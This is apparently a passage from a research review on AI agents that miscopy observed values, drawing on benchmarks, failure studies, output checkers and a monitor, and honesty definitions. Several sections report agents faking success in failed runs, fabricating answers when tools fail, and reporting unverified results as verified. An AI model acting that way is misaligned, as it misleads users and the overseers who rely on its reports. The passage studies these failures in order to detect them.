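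The test is also stricter than most programs need. Python stores an ordinary decimal number to about 16 significant digits, so a mistake in the last ten of these 28 digits would almost never change the stored value.

The study therefore shows that these models often failed to produce a complete list, but it doesn't measure how often they altered a value, which is the error that matters in the M006 case. Missing values are usually easier to catch, because a program can count the values in the list. The study also didn't include any leading proprietary models.

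### Stronger models

In tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and other recent models copied random strings of up to 3,000 letters almost perfectly. In the decimal test, the shortest list, of 100 numbers, had 2,800 digits, and the list of 500 had 14,000. The string-copying results therefore suggest that newer models would do well on 100 random decimals, but they are weak evidence of how the models would do on 500.

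Models have more trouble copying repetitive data. When Guo and colleagues asked Qwen3.5 to copy a row of 300 b's, it produced 79,984 characters. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, found similar problems with data that look more like sensor readings. In June 2026 they gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, lists of 200 to 500 simulated measurements with two decimal places and asked for the same values as a Python list. They also asked the models to copy strings made up of only two symbols. Accuracy fell as the inputs grew, often to well below 50%.

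The measurements were unusually repetitive, though. Each list repeated an exact cycle of 2 to 10 values, so a list of 500 could contain the same ten values fifty times. A copy also failed if it had one value too many or too few. The researchers turned reasoning off for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus and set it to low for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these models may do better with their usual settings.

To test whether repetition caused the errors, Wen and colleagues repeated a short pattern of a's and b's up to a length of 1,000 and then changed some of the letters at random. All three models in this test copied the text more accurately when more of the repetition was broken up. The researchers attribute the errors to the way models keep their place by matching the last few symbols they wrote, but think that models also rely partly on position.

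A model that loses its place in a repetitive list will probably leave out values or add extra ones, which can do more damage than a wrong digit. If a program works out the time of each reading from its place in the list, one missing reading shifts all the later ones to the wrong time, even though every number in the code is a real reading. Most sensor data are noisier than these simulated measurements, and so less repetitive, but a stopped pump may report a flow of 0.00 for hours.

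Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, tested exact copying of contract clauses, passages from scientific papers, code and random strings that resemble security keys. In one random string, a model wrote "Ipv" instead of "IPv" but copied the surrounding characters correctly. The correct token scored only slightly lower than the wrong one. Qwen3-8B's copying errors were concentrated where the correct token had little or no lead over the alternatives, while most correctly copied tokens had a wide lead.

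DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest model in this study, got only 56% of the contract tasks exactly right. But those tasks also required the model to find the right clause, stop at the right place and put the text into a structured format. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 16% to 96% after extra training on the task, so these other requirements probably caused much of the difficulty. On the random strings, which are a better test of copying alone, Qwen3-8B got 67% right before the extra training and 90% after it.

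The consequences of an error also depend on what the model is copying. A security key with one wrong letter will fail as soon as a program tries to use it, which reveals the mistake, but a program will run with a wrong vibration reading and give no sign of the error.

### Code changes that don't match the files

Software also catches some mistakes when a model edits existing code. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (Raju, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 real bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark based on open-source projects. The models received all the files needed for each fix in a context of 64,000 tokens. They had to write the fix in one response as a diff, which lists the lines to remove and add, along with the file and line numbers where the change belongs. Qwen3-Coder-30B fixed 7 bugs, and GPT-5-nano fixed none.

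Some of the diffs named files that didn't exist in the project. Others had wrong line numbers, including one for the plotting library Matplotlib in which the numbers at the top didn't match the lines below. The models made these errors even though they had the right files in context. Software that applies diffs compares them with the files and can reject those that don't match, but there is no such check when a model types a sensor reading into a new program.

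The study is only weak evidence about copying. Models have to count to get line numbers right, unless the files include them. They may also have invented file names rather than miscopied them. Raju and colleagues didn't count how often each kind of error occurred, and they tested only two fairly small models.

GPT-5-nano did much better as an agent, fixing 31 of 100 bugs in runs that mostly stayed below 20,000 to 30,000 tokens. The shorter context may have helped, but an agent can also run its code, read the error messages and try again, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

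### Values found in neither the data nor the output

Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?*, looked directly for invented values. They gave two open models multiple-choice questions about series of measurements, such as whether two series were correlated. In one set-up, the model received the numbers as text and answered without tools. In another, the numbers were already loaded into a Python table, and the model wrote code to analyse them. A third set-up combined the two.

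A language model then checked the reasoning, code and answers for a list of problems. One label, "hallucinated values", covered numbers found in neither the data nor the code's output. Its rate was 0% in all three set-ups. The models gave about 3,500 answers in each set-up, so a rate that rounds to 0% means fewer than 18 cases.

This is some evidence that models rarely invent numbers in such tasks, but the check could have missed many misstated values. A reading copied from the wrong row is still in the data, so the label doesn't cover it. Rechtorík and colleagues describe the judge's input as the agent's reasoning, answer, code and code results. If the judge didn't receive the measurements too, it couldn't confirm that a number came from them. Its labels agreed with human labels 90.3% of the time, but on only 36 examples, which is probably too few to test it on such a rare problem.

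When agents used code, the judge found that they misinterpreted the results in about a third of their answers, but made coding mistakes that affected the result in only 3% to 4%. One agent had to say whether the period of a square wave changed. Its code searched for places where the values switched between positive and negative, and found none in the second half of the series. The agent concluded that the wave had stopped there, but its pattern had changed.

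These agents also didn't have to type the measurements into their code, the step that went wrong in the M006 run, because the code could read them from a table already in memory. The low rates of invented values in this study therefore don't carry over to agents that type their data into the program.

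## How often agents do this and how far the error travels

No published study appears to count carry-forward errors separately. Zeng and colleagues described the problem without giving a rate, and other researchers use error categories that combine it with misreadings, fabrications and bad arithmetic. Their figures still provide indirect evidence. Some show how often agents report numbers with wrong digits, and others show how many failed runs began with a mishandled observation and how long the mistake went unnoticed.

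### Wrong digits in financial reports

In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) came closest to counting these errors directly. They gave agents 540 questions about American companies and investment managers, along with a fixed set of 2,163 official filings and plan documents. The agent searched the documents, quoted the lines it meant to use, chose formulas for any calculations and wrote a short report with citations. A program then compared the numbers in the report with those in the cited documents. It checked the value (whether the digits and arithmetic were right) separately from the binding (whether the number belonged to the company, period, unit and other details the agent had given for it).

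| Model | Numbers checked | Wrong value | Right value, wrong binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,454 | 1.0% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,347 | 1.2% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1,568 | 4.8% | 14.9% |

The two leading models got the value wrong about once in every hundred numbers. Only some of these can be carry-forward errors, because the column also includes lines that the model misquoted from the start and calculations that don't give the stated result. If errors were independent, a report with a hundred such numbers would have a 37% chance of every value being right.

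The agents got the binding wrong much more often, but mostly for other reasons. For example, GPT-6 Astra reported that the Point72 group held 256 shares in the games company Take-Two. The model copied 256 exactly, but that was the holding of one firm in the group, and the whole group held 2,854,645 shares. The last column also includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. But if an agent stated P-14's flow rate correctly and later gave P-15's instead, the column would include that error too.

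The set-up probably made copying easier than it is in a long agent run, because the agent could make at most six searches, each returning five passages, and couldn't browse. The program had no reference figure for 36.8% of the numbers Claude wrote, compared with 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra, so the two models' rates aren't strictly comparable.

### How failed runs begin

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traces 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. In 40 runs, that fault was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In 25 it was a fabrication, and in 10 an agent misread or dropped an observation that was in its input. The other 20 began with problems such as garbled instructions between agents or faulty tools.

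Those ten runs are the closest match, but the number of runs with carry-forward errors could be lower or higher. Some or all of the ten may be first-time misreadings, and some of the 25 fabrications may be misstatements of values that an agent had earlier stated correctly.

The labels are also uncertain. A separate instance of Claude labeled each run, and the researchers have no measure of agreement with human annotators. They did compare the labeled starting points of the faults with existing human labels for 88 of the runs, and 59% were within one step of the human label. That comparison didn't test the kind of fault, and Wang and colleagues say they wouldn't be surprised if a human check changed some of the kinds. The runs come from two collections released in 2025, so they provide little evidence about current systems.

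*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) has more reliable labels. It covers 1,184 failed runs by coding agents, and two people reviewed each run after Claude Opus 4.6 had drafted the labels. In 4.4% of the runs, the decisive error was a misreading of a command's output or an error message. In another 4.1%, the agent carried on despite evidence against its assumption. Unverified assumptions were far more common, at 30.7%. The models, which include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, are again from 2025.

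Misreadings were rarer still in debates between agents. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended in a wrong answer. Agents misread a tool's output or other evidence in 14 of them, and ignored or didn't share such evidence in 300. In 715 they failed to find the evidence they needed or linked it to the wrong thing, and in 567 they relied on weak or fabricated evidence. A debate could fall into more than one of these categories.

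The 14 cases don't reliably show how often agents misread values. Many of the debates were about medical, ethical or general knowledge questions, so the agents had few values to misread. A small model, GPT-5.4-nano, assigned most of the labels from condensed records of the debates. Its labels matched human ones well overall in a sample of 200, but at a rate of 14 in 3,211, a sample that size would contain about one misreading, too few to test that label.

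Pitre and colleagues also looked at 500 debates that ended correctly. Errors in using tools or evidence were about as common in these debates (39%) as in the failed ones (38%), so an agent can mishandle evidence in a failed run without that causing the failure.

Misread observations explain a small minority of failures in all three studies. The researchers counted runs, each of which may contain thousands of values, so the studies don't show how often a model miscopies a value.

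### How long the mistake goes unnoticed

Wang and colleagues counted the steps between the original fault and the agents' delivery of the failed result. The median was 8.5 steps for misread or dropped observations and 5 for fabrications. They suggest that agents usually accept and report an invented fact within a few turns, but carry a misread observation for more steps before it surfaces.

The difference could also come from the systems in which the errors occurred. About 23 of the 25 fabrications were in CaptainAgent, whose runs are short and whose median distance for faults of all kinds was 5 steps. Magentic-One's runs are much longer, and its median was 18 steps. If more of the misread observations came from Magentic-One, that alone could explain their longer distance. Ten cases are too few to separate the two explanations.

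In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but continued anyway. One agent that was supposed to check distances to gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

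This matters for carry-forward errors because the original observation is always there to contradict them, unless the harness has removed it. The result suggests that keeping P-14's reading in the context doesn't ensure that the agent will go back to it. But the sample contains only failed runs, so a run in which the agent noticed and fixed its mistake probably isn't included. Zhao and colleagues, who also examined 610 successful runs, found that agents had recovered from at least one error in 71% of them. Agents responded to a sign of trouble in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs before the run became unrecoverable.

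An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but still relied on the same false belief.

Coding agents often make the decisive mistake well before any sign of failure appears. In the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, half of the decisive errors had occurred by step 7, but the median first visible sign of failure came at about step 16. In one run, a command to enter a project's folder failed at step 2 without an error message. The agent assumed it had worked and built a website in the wrong place. It got its first error message at step 23, when it tried to save its work to the project. A mistyped sensor reading, by contrast, may never cause an error message.

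Research agents can carry an early mistake into a long report. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) introduce *DeepHalluBench*, a test of agents that search the web repeatedly and write up what they find. Of its 100 tasks, the researchers chose 75 because two other agents had hallucinated most on them, and altered the other 25 so that they had no answer. Depending on the agent, 9.8% to 15.1% of claims were not supported by anything the agent had retrieved. These rates are rough because the software that checked the claims was right only 87% to 95% of the time on two standard fact-checking tests.

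In the five agents whose planning was visible, only 0.2% to 1.8% of actions seemed to build on earlier hallucinations. But an action here is something like a new search. A wrong figure that an agent copies from its notes into its report counts as a claim, so this measure doesn't include it.

Zhan and colleagues also tested whether an earlier false claim implied a later one. In Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that implied a later error occurred in the first third of the run. The test can't prove that one error caused the other, since an agent might make both independently. Agents used less of what they retrieved as a run went on, which may make it harder for a later source to correct an early mistake.

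Agents don't reliably correct each other's mistakes. In about 61% of the debates that Pitre and colleagues ran, most agents initially agreed on a wrong answer, and the group reached the right one in only a third of those. The agents' stated confidence also rose by 10.5 points in debates that ended on a wrong answer, compared with 5.5 points in those that ended on the right one.

### Finding the step that went wrong

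Counting carry-forward errors requires finding the step where the value changed. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do this for hallucinations in general, using 693 runs, 443 of which contained a hallucination that led to a wrong answer.

Their definition of the responsible step is causal. Let y(τ) be the answer that run τ produces and y* the correct answer. Let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run that results from correcting step t and letting the agent continue. The steps that could have saved the run, and the one responsible for its failure, are

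H(τ) = {t : y(τ) ≠ y* and y(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = y*}, t* = min H(τ)

Suppose an agent reads 37.82 correctly at step 3, writes 37.28 in its notes at step 40 and copies that into its report at step 55. Correcting either step 40 or step 55 would fix the report, so the responsible step is the earlier one. Human annotators traced errors back in this way and agreed on the step in 77.9% of cases before discussing their disagreements.

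Models did much worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best when it received the whole run at once, finding the right step in 41.1% of cases, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. GPT-5 found it in 32.7%. When GPT-5 instead read the run one step at a time and stopped at the first error, it reached 42.7%, but used more than three times as many tokens. It also did worse on longer runs, finding the right step in 40.3% of runs with up to five steps and 23.9% of those with eleven or more.

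Errors in using tools were the hardest to find. The five proprietary models located 11.6% of them on average, and GPT-5 located 4.9%, below the 7.2% expected from guessing. This category includes wrong arguments in tool calls, where misstated values often end up.

Liu and colleagues made the test hard on purpose by leaving out every run on which four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed about whether and where a hallucination occurred. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, the results are a reason to be careful with studies that rely on a language model alone to decide where an error began.

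### How labels hide the error

None of these labelling schemes has a category for a value that the agent stated correctly and later got wrong. The table shows where two such errors would probably go. In both cases, the agent first correctly states P-14's flow rate as 37.82. In one it later writes 37.28, which no pump had, and in the other it writes P-15's reading.

| Scheme | Writes 37.28 | Writes P-15's reading |
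|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Fabrication | Misread or dropped observation |
| Zhao and colleagues | Failure to carry out a reasonable plan | The same, or misread output |
| Pitre and colleagues | Fabricated evidence or calculation error | Evidence linked to the wrong thing |
| Liu and colleagues | Wrong tool argument or misleading summary | The same |
| Zhan and colleagues | Fabrication | Fabrication |
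| Zhu and colleagues | Wrong value | Right value, wrong binding |

The term "fabrication" makes miscopying the hardest to identify, because it covers both agents that miscopy a reading and agents that never looked it up. Wang and colleagues use it whenever an agent asserts a fact that it didn't observe, which includes the flow of 37.28 because no agent observed that value. Zhan and colleagues use it for any claim that the retrieved evidence doesn't support.

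*AgentHallu* divides errors into five broad categories, with 14 narrower ones within them: planning, retrieval, reasoning, human interaction and tool use are the broad ones. The label for a miscopied value depends mainly on where the value appears. A miscopied value in a tool call is grouped with 36 other wrong arguments, while one in a summary of retrieved material is grouped with 46 misleading summaries. Liu and colleagues deliberately balanced the categories, so these numbers don't show how common each error is.

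Labeling schemes that focus on one cause per run miss further cases. If an agent makes a bad plan at step 2 and misstates a reading at step 40, the plan will usually be labeled as the cause. Wang and colleagues allowed for a second, independent fault and found that 34 runs had one, but their breakdown by type of fault covers only the first.

A wrong number near the end of a failed run may be a fabrication rather than a slip. Zhao and colleagues found that agents faked success in 26% of failed runs, and that 84% of this faking began at or after the point from which the agent never recovered. An agent that can't get the pump data might invent a plausible flow rate so that its report looks complete.

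### What a proper count would need

A rate needs a denominator. The natural one is the number of times a model restates a value that it has already stated correctly:

r = wrong restatements / all restatements

Researchers would have to search whole runs for these errors, including successful runs and runs in which the agent corrected itself. They would match each number the agent states to an observation, allowing for rounding, unit conversion and newer readings. *LOCA-bench* would suit this well because its researchers know every correct value in advance.

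The sample would also have to be large. If a model makes no mistakes in n independent restatements, its error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is under one in a thousand would therefore take about 3,000 restatements without an error.

When an agent's errors are this rare, the checker's mistakes can outnumber them. When Zhu and colleagues first ran their scoring program on Claude's reports, 70.8% of the numbers passed the binding check. After they fixed 18 kinds of fault in the program, 93.8% of the numbers in the same reports passed. People would need to review every apparent carry-forward error and a sample of the restatements that passed.

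Some wrong values come from the harness or a tool rather than the agent's model. In 25 of 58 Magentic-One runs that Wang and colleagues scanned, a content filter stopped the lead agent and the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) describes an agent whose retrieval tool uses a second language model to read company filings. If the second model misstates a figure, the agent can copy the tool's output exactly and still be wrong.

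It is hard to measure how often a misstated value changes a later decision, because a model can decide differently even when it sees the same data twice. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* measures this kind of variation by comparing consecutive runs of an unchanged agent and counting "flips", criteria that one run meets and the other doesn't. Suppose one model summarises the pump readings and another uses the summary to decide which pumps to service. If 12 decisions in 100 changed when the second model saw the summary instead of the original readings, and 9 in 100 changed when it saw the original readings again, the summary would account for only about three. Researchers would then have to check whether a misstated value caused those three changes, since a summary can also change a decision by leaving something out.

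Finally, testing whether long contexts amplify the error would mean varying the length of the context while keeping the number of restatements the same.

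## Whether an output is grounded in what the agent observed

An agent can run the right query, receive the right reading and still deliver a report that its data don't support. An output is grounded if every claim in it follows from the agent's observations by valid steps. The argument that carry-forward errors prevent this has three premises:

1. An output is grounded only if every claim in it follows from the agent's observations by valid steps.
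2. In a carry-forward error, the agent replaces an observed value with a different one, and no valid step leads from the first to the second.
3. The output states the wrong value, or a conclusion that the agent drew from it.

The output therefore isn't grounded, even though the agent retrieved the right evidence. *Beyond Fluency* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by Google engineers, similarly argues that when an agent misinterprets a perfectly relevant document, it cancels out its success in finding it.

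The second premise is true by definition, but the third can be false. If an agent makes a carry-forward error and corrects it before writing the report, the error still occurred, but the report is grounded.

### Luck, citations and arithmetic

A correct answer reached by luck shows that the first premise is ambiguous. Suppose pump P-14's minimum flow is 35 litres per minute, and the agent miscopies a reading of 37.82 as 37.28, then reports only that the pump is above its minimum. The report is true and follows from the real reading, but the agent inferred it from the wrong one. The claim isn't grounded if "valid steps" means the steps the agent took. If any valid route from the real reading is enough, the claim is grounded, and the argument covers only outputs that the copying error made wrong.

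The looser reading suits someone who only has to decide whether to service this pump. Someone deciding whether to trust the agent with a hundred more pumps needs the stricter one, because if the minimum had been 37.5, the same mistake would have led the agent to fail a healthy pump. The stricter reading is much harder to test because it requires a reliable record of how the agent reasoned.

An agent can break a rule and still produce a grounded output. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes customer-service agents that had to use a calculator tool but sometimes did sums in their replies, such as "$248 + $259 = $507". The sum is right and follows from the two prices, so the claim is grounded on either reading.

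A claim can have a citation and still be ungrounded. In the financial test by Zhu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 gave ExxonMobil's current debt as 4,892. The company had reported that number for long-term debt due within one year, which is only part of its current debt of 4,955. A reader who followed the citation would find the number and might not check further. Zhu and colleagues therefore check separately whether the cited passage supports both the number and what the agent says it measures.

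Like converted units, other derived numbers can be grounded without appearing in any observation. If P-14 reads 37.82 and then 35.10 half an hour later, an agent can correctly report a fall of 2.72, or 7.2%. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) defines faithful reporting as stating only data contained in the tools' responses. Taken literally, this would rule out 2.72, though the paper leaves that decision to a language model. *Vibe-Trading* (2026), which describes software for trading agents, has a more precise rule. The calculation must give the reported result, and there must be evidence for every number in it.

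The second half of that rule catches carry-forward errors. If an agent starts from the incorrect value 37.28, it will report an incorrect fall of 2.18, or 5.8%, even though its arithmetic is correct.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and company reports, propose a record that separates such cases. It has five entries, each marked yes, no or unknown:

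- **U:** the reasoning uses an unsupported premise.
- **I:** it contains an invalid inference.
- **P:** later steps reuse a confirmed error.
- **C:** the answer contradicts the visible reasoning.
- **A:** the system broke a policy set in advance, such as a rule that it must verify numbers before releasing them.

The agent that reports a fall of 2.18 states an unsupported premise and reuses it (U and P), but it makes no invalid inference, and its answer agrees with its calculation. If the agent instead uses 37.82 throughout its reasoning and writes 37.28 only in the report, its answer contradicts its reasoning (C). The labels for the same kind of slip therefore depend on whether it happens in the reasoning or only in the report.

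Agreement between a model's answer and its reasoning is weak evidence that either is right. In one example from the survey, a model gives the remainder of 1024 divided by 33 as 29 instead of 1. It makes three similar mistakes, multiplies the results and answers 27, when the correct answer is 3. The answer matches the reasoning, so comparing the two would not reveal the errors.

Two people filled in the record for the same 48 runs and agreed fairly well. Their agreement scores were 0.65 for unsupported premises, 0.73 for invalid inferences and 0.86 for reuse, where 1 is perfect agreement.

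### When a grounded answer is false

An answer grounded in what the agent observed can still be false if the observations are wrong. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested this by making tools fail. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and a local web server, and introduced nine kinds of fault, such as timeouts, refused permissions and incomplete results. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table and gave no error message. The agent added up those rows and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", but the true total was $48,750.

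The agent added correctly and misquoted nothing, so it did not make a carry-forward error. If it had good reason to think that a successful call returns the whole table, its claim about "all rows" is grounded in what it observed, and the fault lies with the tool. Otherwise, it made a bad inference by assuming that the data were complete.

In a clearer example from *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a tool returns a number that is wrong by 20% to 60% but looks normal. An agent that copies this number exactly gives an answer that is grounded but false. An ungrounded answer can also be true. If P-14's meter is badly calibrated, an agent that miscopies 37.82 as 40 may state the true flow by accident.

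Kaynar and colleagues tested agents in 2,100 runs with faults. The agents answered correctly in 45.6% of these runs, admitted failure or gave no answer in 37.1%, and stated something wrong or unsupported as fact in 17.3%. The researchers call this last group fabrications, using the word broadly enough to include the $32,000 answer, although the agent invented nothing.

How often agents fabricated answers depended heavily on the kind of fault. They did so in 38.3% of runs with incomplete results, compared with 15.3% when the system refused them permission. The figure for incomplete results is probably too low, because the fault didn't change the data in at least 84 of those runs. A further experiment varied only what the faulty call returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs when the call returned partial data, 19.8% when it returned an empty result, and 16.0% when it returned a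 message that the data were unavailable.

Agents rarely questioned data that looked plausible. In 554 of 609 runs where a tool returned incomplete or garbled data, they repeated the call at most once. Written reasoning seemed to help, since fabricated answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of all runs with faults when agents worked without it.

### A monitor that checks answers against tool output

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor, which uses a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to supervise the agent. Once an error message has appeared, the monitor reviews every step and can give the agent advice. Before the agent submits its answer, the monitor runs up to four checks:

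1. Code extracts the main values in the answer and objects if none of them appears in any tool's output.
2. If the answer contains no value that code can check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
3. For sums, averages and counts, code repeats the calculation from the rows the agent retrieved. This happens before the first check can reject a correct total for not appearing in the data.
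4. In the remaining cases, the supervising model checks whether the agent has answered a different question from the one asked.

When the monitor objects to an answer, the agent gets one chance to revise it. The objection doesn't block the answer, so the monitor can be wrong without ruining a good run.

With the monitor, fabricated answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8% and correct ones rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Without the fourth check, the figures were 13.4% and 54.7%. The study doesn't seem to separate the effect of comparing values from that of the advice given during the run, so the improvement doesn't measure how well value checks work alone. Results also varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer fabricated answers, but its correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points.

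The monitor uses a lot of compute. It called the supervising model 6.4 times per run on average, while the agent took 11 steps. The final checks add at most one of these calls, because most of the checks are ordinary code. An earlier version only asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated, and it was much less reliable. Of its 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 were to correct ones.

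Incomplete data remained the main weakness. In runs with incomplete data, the full monitor reduced fabricated answers only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and without the fourth check it didn't reduce them at all. In 224 of 324 such runs, the monitor never acted because no error message had appeared. When it did check a total, it used the same incomplete rows as the agent. It also rejected some correct answers that needed a further step, such as converting a total into another unit.

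The first check has two more gaps that matter for carry-forward errors. It fails a report only if none of the main values appears in the tool output, so a report with nine correct readings and one wrong one would pass. It also searches every tool's output, including that of programs the agent wrote, so it would accept 2.46 for M006 if the agent's own Python program had printed it. *Vibe-Trading* avoids a similar problem by excluding files that the model wrote or edited from the evidence. A checker for agents that write code would also have to exclude the output of programs that contain data the agent typed in.

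### Why matching digits isn't enough

Suppose the factory's log also contains a machine M011, whose vibration at 12:30 really was 2.46. (M011 and its reading are invented.) The program below checks the agent's claim about M006 in two ways.

```python
log = {("M006", "12:30", "vibration"): 1.61,
       ("M011", "12:30", "vibration"): 2.46}

binding = ("M006", "12:30", "vibration")
claimed = 2.46

print(claimed in log.values())    # True
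print(log[binding] == claimed)    # False
```

The first test checks whether 2.46 occurs anywhere in the log, and the value passes because it appears there for M011. The second test looks up the reading for the right machine, time and quantity, which is 1.61, so 2.46 fails.

Such coincidences are common in large logs. If a log contains 1,000 readings spread evenly and independently over the 500 values from 0.00 to 4.99, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong value appears somewhere in it is

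1 − (1 − 1/500)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) compared the numbers in papers written by AI research agents with the files from the agents' experiments. Human reviewers found 53 unsupported numbers in a sample from 18 papers. Of these, 47 appeared in the agent's files, but for a different experiment, measure or run. One paper reported a "multiplier" of 1.57, but the matching line in the files recorded that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. A test that checked only whether the digits appeared in the files accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers.

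A paper has no neat labels for machine, time and quantity, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues compare the words around a number with the words that label each matching entry in the files. If C is the set of words around the claim and E the set for the entry, the score is

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

The program certifies a number if the number's best score is at least 0.12 and higher than the scores of up to ten slightly altered versions of it. Reviewers judged 78 of the 85 certified numbers to be properly supported. But the program certified only about a third of the supported numbers, and most of the numbers it didn't certify were also supported. A failed match therefore warrants a closer look but doesn't prove an error.

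This method could still miss the M006 error. The claim's labels are "M006", "12:30" and "vibration", and M011's row shares two of them, so it scores 2 / (√4 × √3), or about 0.58. The program would certify 2.46 unless a nearby value, such as 2.44 or 2.48, matched an equally similar row. When the data have exact labels, a checker should require all of them to match.

Language models also often accept numbers from the wrong source as supported. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the reviewers, recognised 95% of the supported numbers but accepted 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong source.

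The comparison of values also has to be strict. *ScientistOne* (2026), a research system that links numbers to log lines as it writes them, allows differences of up to 5%, so it would accept 37.28 in place of 37.82. The comparison should also cover direction, because in the financial test, 20 of 350 statements about increases or decreases had the right digits but the wrong direction.

### Checking the answer, the outcome or the whole run

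What a check can detect depends on what it has to compare. The table shows this for a report on P-14.

| What is checked | Can catch | Will miss |
|---|---|---|
| The report alone | Contradictions and impossible values | A plausible wrong value such as 37.28 |
| The report and the tool output | Values that differ from the readings | Faulty readings, and conclusions that are right by luck |
| The final file or database, against a known answer | Wrong entries, whatever caused them | Wrong statements to the user, and slips that didn't affect the result |
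| The whole run | The step where the value changed, and slips the agent corrected | Faulty readings, and errors in hidden reasoning |

Checking the final state can catch a wrong value that ends up in a file, as in the M006 run, but it can miss cases where the agent updates a database correctly and then misinforms the user. Cao and colleagues looked for such cases in tests where agents handled airline bookings and shop orders. GPT-5 reported the retrieved data faithfully in 97% to 99% of runs, but Mistral-Large-3 did so in only 45% of the airline runs. Its errors included invented flight details and miscalculated refunds. Depending on the model and the type of task, 27% to 78% of the runs that the benchmark scored as successes broke at least one of six requirements. Most of these requirements concern company policy and the user's wishes, so the range is a poor measure of how often agents misstate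 values.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested how much a language model gains from seeing the whole run. He took correct runs of a simulated support desk and changed one step in each, for example by skipping a check before a refund. He scored the model by the share of altered runs it flagged minus the share of correct originals it flagged.

Four of the six kinds of change left the agent's reply as it was. A model given only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these runs, but it flagged the originals just as often, so these rates don't show that it detected the changes. When the same model had to check every step, it flagged all of these runs and none of the 100 correct ones.

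That model was much worse at checking the reply itself. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to some replies. The model always caught one of the four, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. A value that an agent miscopies into its final message is also an error in the reply, so a judge may need to compare each claim in the reply with the tool output, as well as see the whole run. The model tested was fairly small, with 14 billion parameters, and stronger ones may do better.

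If the agent's reasoning is hidden, someone with access to the database can see that 37.28 is wrong, but not whether the agent misread the number, miscopied it later or made it up. Yu and colleagues make the same point about their remainder example, where anyone can recalculate the answer but only the full reasoning shows where it went wrong.

### Whether a wrong restatement is dishonest

A person who copies 37.82 as 37.28 has made a mistake rather than told a lie. *The Polite Liar* (2025) applies the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of lying to language models. In that account, a liar must know or believe something true in order to conceal it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a football referee who honestly says something false when relaying a linesman's mistaken offside call.

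A language model's beliefs are hard to determine. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines dishonesty as stating something "believed" to be false, and incompetence as stating something false that the system assesses as true. It adds that honesty has no practical definition where researchers can't tell what a model takes to be true.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, try to make honesty testable without referring to intent. They say that a system has an "honesty bug" if

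F(x) = 1 and S(jₚ, p) ≠ S(y, p) for some statement p

Here F(x) = 1 means that the task x requires faithful reporting, jₚ is the model's judgment about p when it makes its final claim, and y is the model's output. S is 1 if the judgment or output affirms p and 0 if it denies p. When the model's original reasoning is available, it serves as evidence of the model's judgment.

Suppose an agent reports that P-14's flow at 09:40 was 37.28. If its reasoning has 37.82 to the end, the report contradicts the agent's judgment, so this counts as an honesty bug. But if the agent wrote 37.28 earlier and relied on it from then on, the report matches its latest judgment, and there is no honesty bug. Xiao and colleagues accept this second result, noting that an agent that has lost an observation may faithfully report a mistaken judgment. If the reasoning isn't available and there is no other good evidence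 of the agent's judgment, the verdict is "inconclusive".

This definition therefore counts an innocent slip as an honesty bug or not depending only on when it happened. That may be acceptable for software testing, which aims to find unreliable reports. But Yu and colleagues point out that evidence of deception requires signs that the system was concealing something in pursuit of a goal, and an honesty bug alone doesn't provide them. Finding the right value in the model's hidden state, as Karim and colleagues sometimes did, wouldn't be enough either. Their probes show that the information was available, but not that the model had judged 37.82 to be correct and chosen to write something else.

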